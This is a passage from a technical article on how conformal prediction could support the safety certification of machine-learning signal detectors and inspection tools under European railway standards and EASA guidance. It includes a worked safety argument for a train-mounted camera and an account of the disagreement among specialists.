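The target in the damage-inspection example was 95% accuracy, and an error rate of 5% is well within reach of conformal prediction. Even if the guarantee must hold with 95% confidence for the particular calibration set used, 59 independent examples of damage are enough for a finite margin. The work needed for approval also depends on how people use the output. EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its results. If inspectors checked only the photographs that the tool flagged as doubtful, they would be relying on it for all the others, and it would need qualification to a level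 that matched the risk.

### The railway standards

European railway engineers mainly use three standards. EN 50126 covers safety and reliability over a system's whole life, EN 50129 covers the safety case for electronic signalling systems, and EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers software. Like the aviation software standard, EN 50716 requires engineers to trace software back to written requirements, so a network that learned from photographs causes the same difficulty.

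EU law gives a railway company three ways to show that the risk from a significant change is acceptable. It can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. An independent body then assesses the work. Learned signal recognition has no long-established code and few comparable systems, so a conformal error rate fits most naturally in the explicit estimate.

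That rate might not be low enough. In *Can We Reconcile Safety Objectives with Machine Learning Performances?*, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022) found that machine learning fell far short of the safety objectives in both of their examples, one from railways and one from cars. They discuss several ways to reduce the error rate, including combining different models, adding monitors, rejecting doubtful cases, using several images in succession, and applying conformal prediction.

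Unlike the others, conformal prediction leaves the model's mistakes as they are. It makes the answers less precise so that fewer of them count as wrong. This reduces risk only if the rest of the system can safely use a less precise answer.

### How a design can use prediction sets

How much imprecision is tolerable depends on the component that receives the prediction, which in the railway camera is the signal reader. The detector's engineers can offer the reader's designers a choice of margins, such as one for 90% coverage and a wider one for 95%, and the designers can say which boxes the reader can handle. The designers have to test the reader on the enlarged boxes, because it may do worse when a box includes a second signal or a lot of background.

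Conformal prediction also gives engineers a rule for setting a margin or threshold that an assessor can check. Given the calibration errors and the chosen error rate, the assessor can sort the errors and confirm the margin within minutes. A margin that an engineer picked by looking at examples is much harder to defend. If the team retrains the detector, they can apply the same rule again, provided the calibration images stayed out of the new training data.

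The size of a set can trigger a handover to a person or a simpler backup system. Suppose the signal reader produces sets of signal types with 95% coverage and acts only when a set contains a single type, which happens 80% of the time. All the misses could be among these single-type sets, so the error rate when the system acts could be as high as

0.05 / 0.80 = 6.25%.

If single-type sets made up only 20% of cases, the limit would rise to 25%. Engineers who want a lower limit need to test the accepted answers separately on fresh data. They also need to count the handovers, because on a line with a signal every two minutes, handing over one signal in ten would interrupt the driver three times an hour. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and expects applicants to explain the alerts, the training and the means of taking back control.

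If signal types can be ranked by how restrictive they are, the system can avoid a handover by showing the most restrictive type in the set. It would show "caution" for a set containing "caution" and "clear". This advice is at least as restrictive as the real signal whenever the set contains the true type, so it is too permissive in at most 5% of cases on average. An empty set has to count as "stop". The drawback is unnecessary warnings, and a driver who gets too many of them may start to ignore the system.

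Engineers can also use data reserved for the purpose to compare the size of models' prediction sets at the same error rate. A detector that finds only easy signals can look accurate, so they can count every missed signal as an infinite error. A detector that misses 12% of signals then has no finite margin at a 10% error rate, however accurate its boxes are for the signals it finds.

### A safety argument for a signal detector

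Consider a camera that advises drivers on secondary lines, where drivers still have to observe every signal themselves. Call one train going past one signal a passage. The engineers want to claim:

*In daylight, on the listed lines, the enlarged box encloses the whole signal at a distance of 150 metres on at least 90% of passages, with 95% confidence.*

To gather evidence, they fit cameras to ordinary trains and record for a year. They use the known positions of the signals to find every daytime passage, so the choice of images doesn't depend on a detector. They draw 1,000 passages at random, and people mark the signal in the frame taken at 150 metres. The score is the largest of the box's four errors, or infinity if no box overlaps the signal enough.

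The margin is the 916th smallest score, the rank that gives 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage, so up to 84 passages can lie beyond it. If the detector missed the signal on 30 of them, up to 54 more can have boxes that are too far out. If it missed 85 or more, there is no finite margin and the claim fails.

If this were an aircraft system, EASA's objective LM-14 would also require a check on test data. The engineers might draw another 300 passages, but they need to decide beforehand what counts as success. To prove 90% coverage again from the test alone, at 95% confidence, they could accept at most 21 misses. The margin would usually fail that test, because the 916th score misses 8.5% of passages on average, or about 25 in 300. Forty or more misses would be strong evidence against the claim. Between 22 and 39 misses would neither prove the claim independently nor contradict it. If the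 assessor requires independent proof, the engineers have to start with a wider margin or collect more test passages.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions that the 1,000 errors cannot support by themselves.

| Assumption | Further evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Future passages resemble those in the recorded year | Records of changes to signals and track, and a labelled sample every month | That no new condition will appear between samples |
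| Nobody used the calibration images to choose the detector or the error rate | A dated plan, and a separate team that keeps the images until the detector is final | That the engineers learned nothing from similar footage |
| The marked boxes are correct | Two people mark each image independently and compare results | That they do not make the same mistake |
| The trains run the same system that the engineers calibrated | Calibration on images from production cameras, processed by the onboard computer | That dirt, wear or a knock will not change the images later |
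| The signal reader works with enlarged boxes | Tests of the reader on those boxes | How it behaves when a box still cuts off part of the signal |

Even if every assumption holds, the claim gives no specific guarantee for "stop" signals, so the engineers would need a separate claim for them. With 100 independent passages at "stop", the margin for the same 95% confidence would be the 96th smallest score.

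The claim also covers only one step towards correct advice. Suppose the reader misidentifies 1% of signals when the box encloses them completely. The advice could then be wrong or missing on up to 11% of passages, the sum of the two failure rates. The safety of the train has to rest on the driver and any existing train protection. The file therefore needs evidence that the camera does not make drivers less attentive, since EASA notes that operators may trust a system too much. The margin also does not prevent false detections, such as the reader taking a lamp for a "clear" signal.

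The limits of the calibration data belong in the operating instructions as well as in the statistical analysis. A railway safety case under EN 50129 includes application conditions, which the operator must respect for the safety argument to remain valid. Here they would restrict the system to daylight, the listed lines and the tested type of camera. A company would have to record night-time passages and recalibrate before using the system at night.

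### Approved products and the disagreement among specialists

EASA's September paper names no approved product that relies on a conformal guarantee. The French studies of railway signals and runways are trials, and the trial at Air Liquide concerned gas deliveries, which need no such approval. EASA has applied its concept papers to some certification projects involving machine learning, but applicants rarely publish the evidence in their files.

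Certification specialists disagree about how much conformal prediction could add. In its proposal for signal recognition, DEEL's working group in Toulouse favoured adding statistical guarantees to the usual safety calculations. Alecu and colleagues question whether such techniques can bring machine learning to the required level, although some of them have worked on these guarantees themselves, including Sébastien Gerchinovitz, a co-author of the braking study.

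Both groups accept the mathematics but weigh it against different needs. An error rate of a few per cent is useful for an aid whose mistakes a driver or inspector can catch, but far too high for a function that has to be safe by itself. MLEAP's results raise a doubt even about the aid, because the applicant may be unable to show that the calibration data are representative.

The uncertainty extends beyond Europe and beyond conformal prediction. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report on work from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify airborne machine learning with confidence. EASA says in its concept paper that it will complete its list of anticipated means of compliance partly from discussions within certification projects. The first applicant to put a conformal result in a file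 would therefore help decide what EASA accepts from later applicants.
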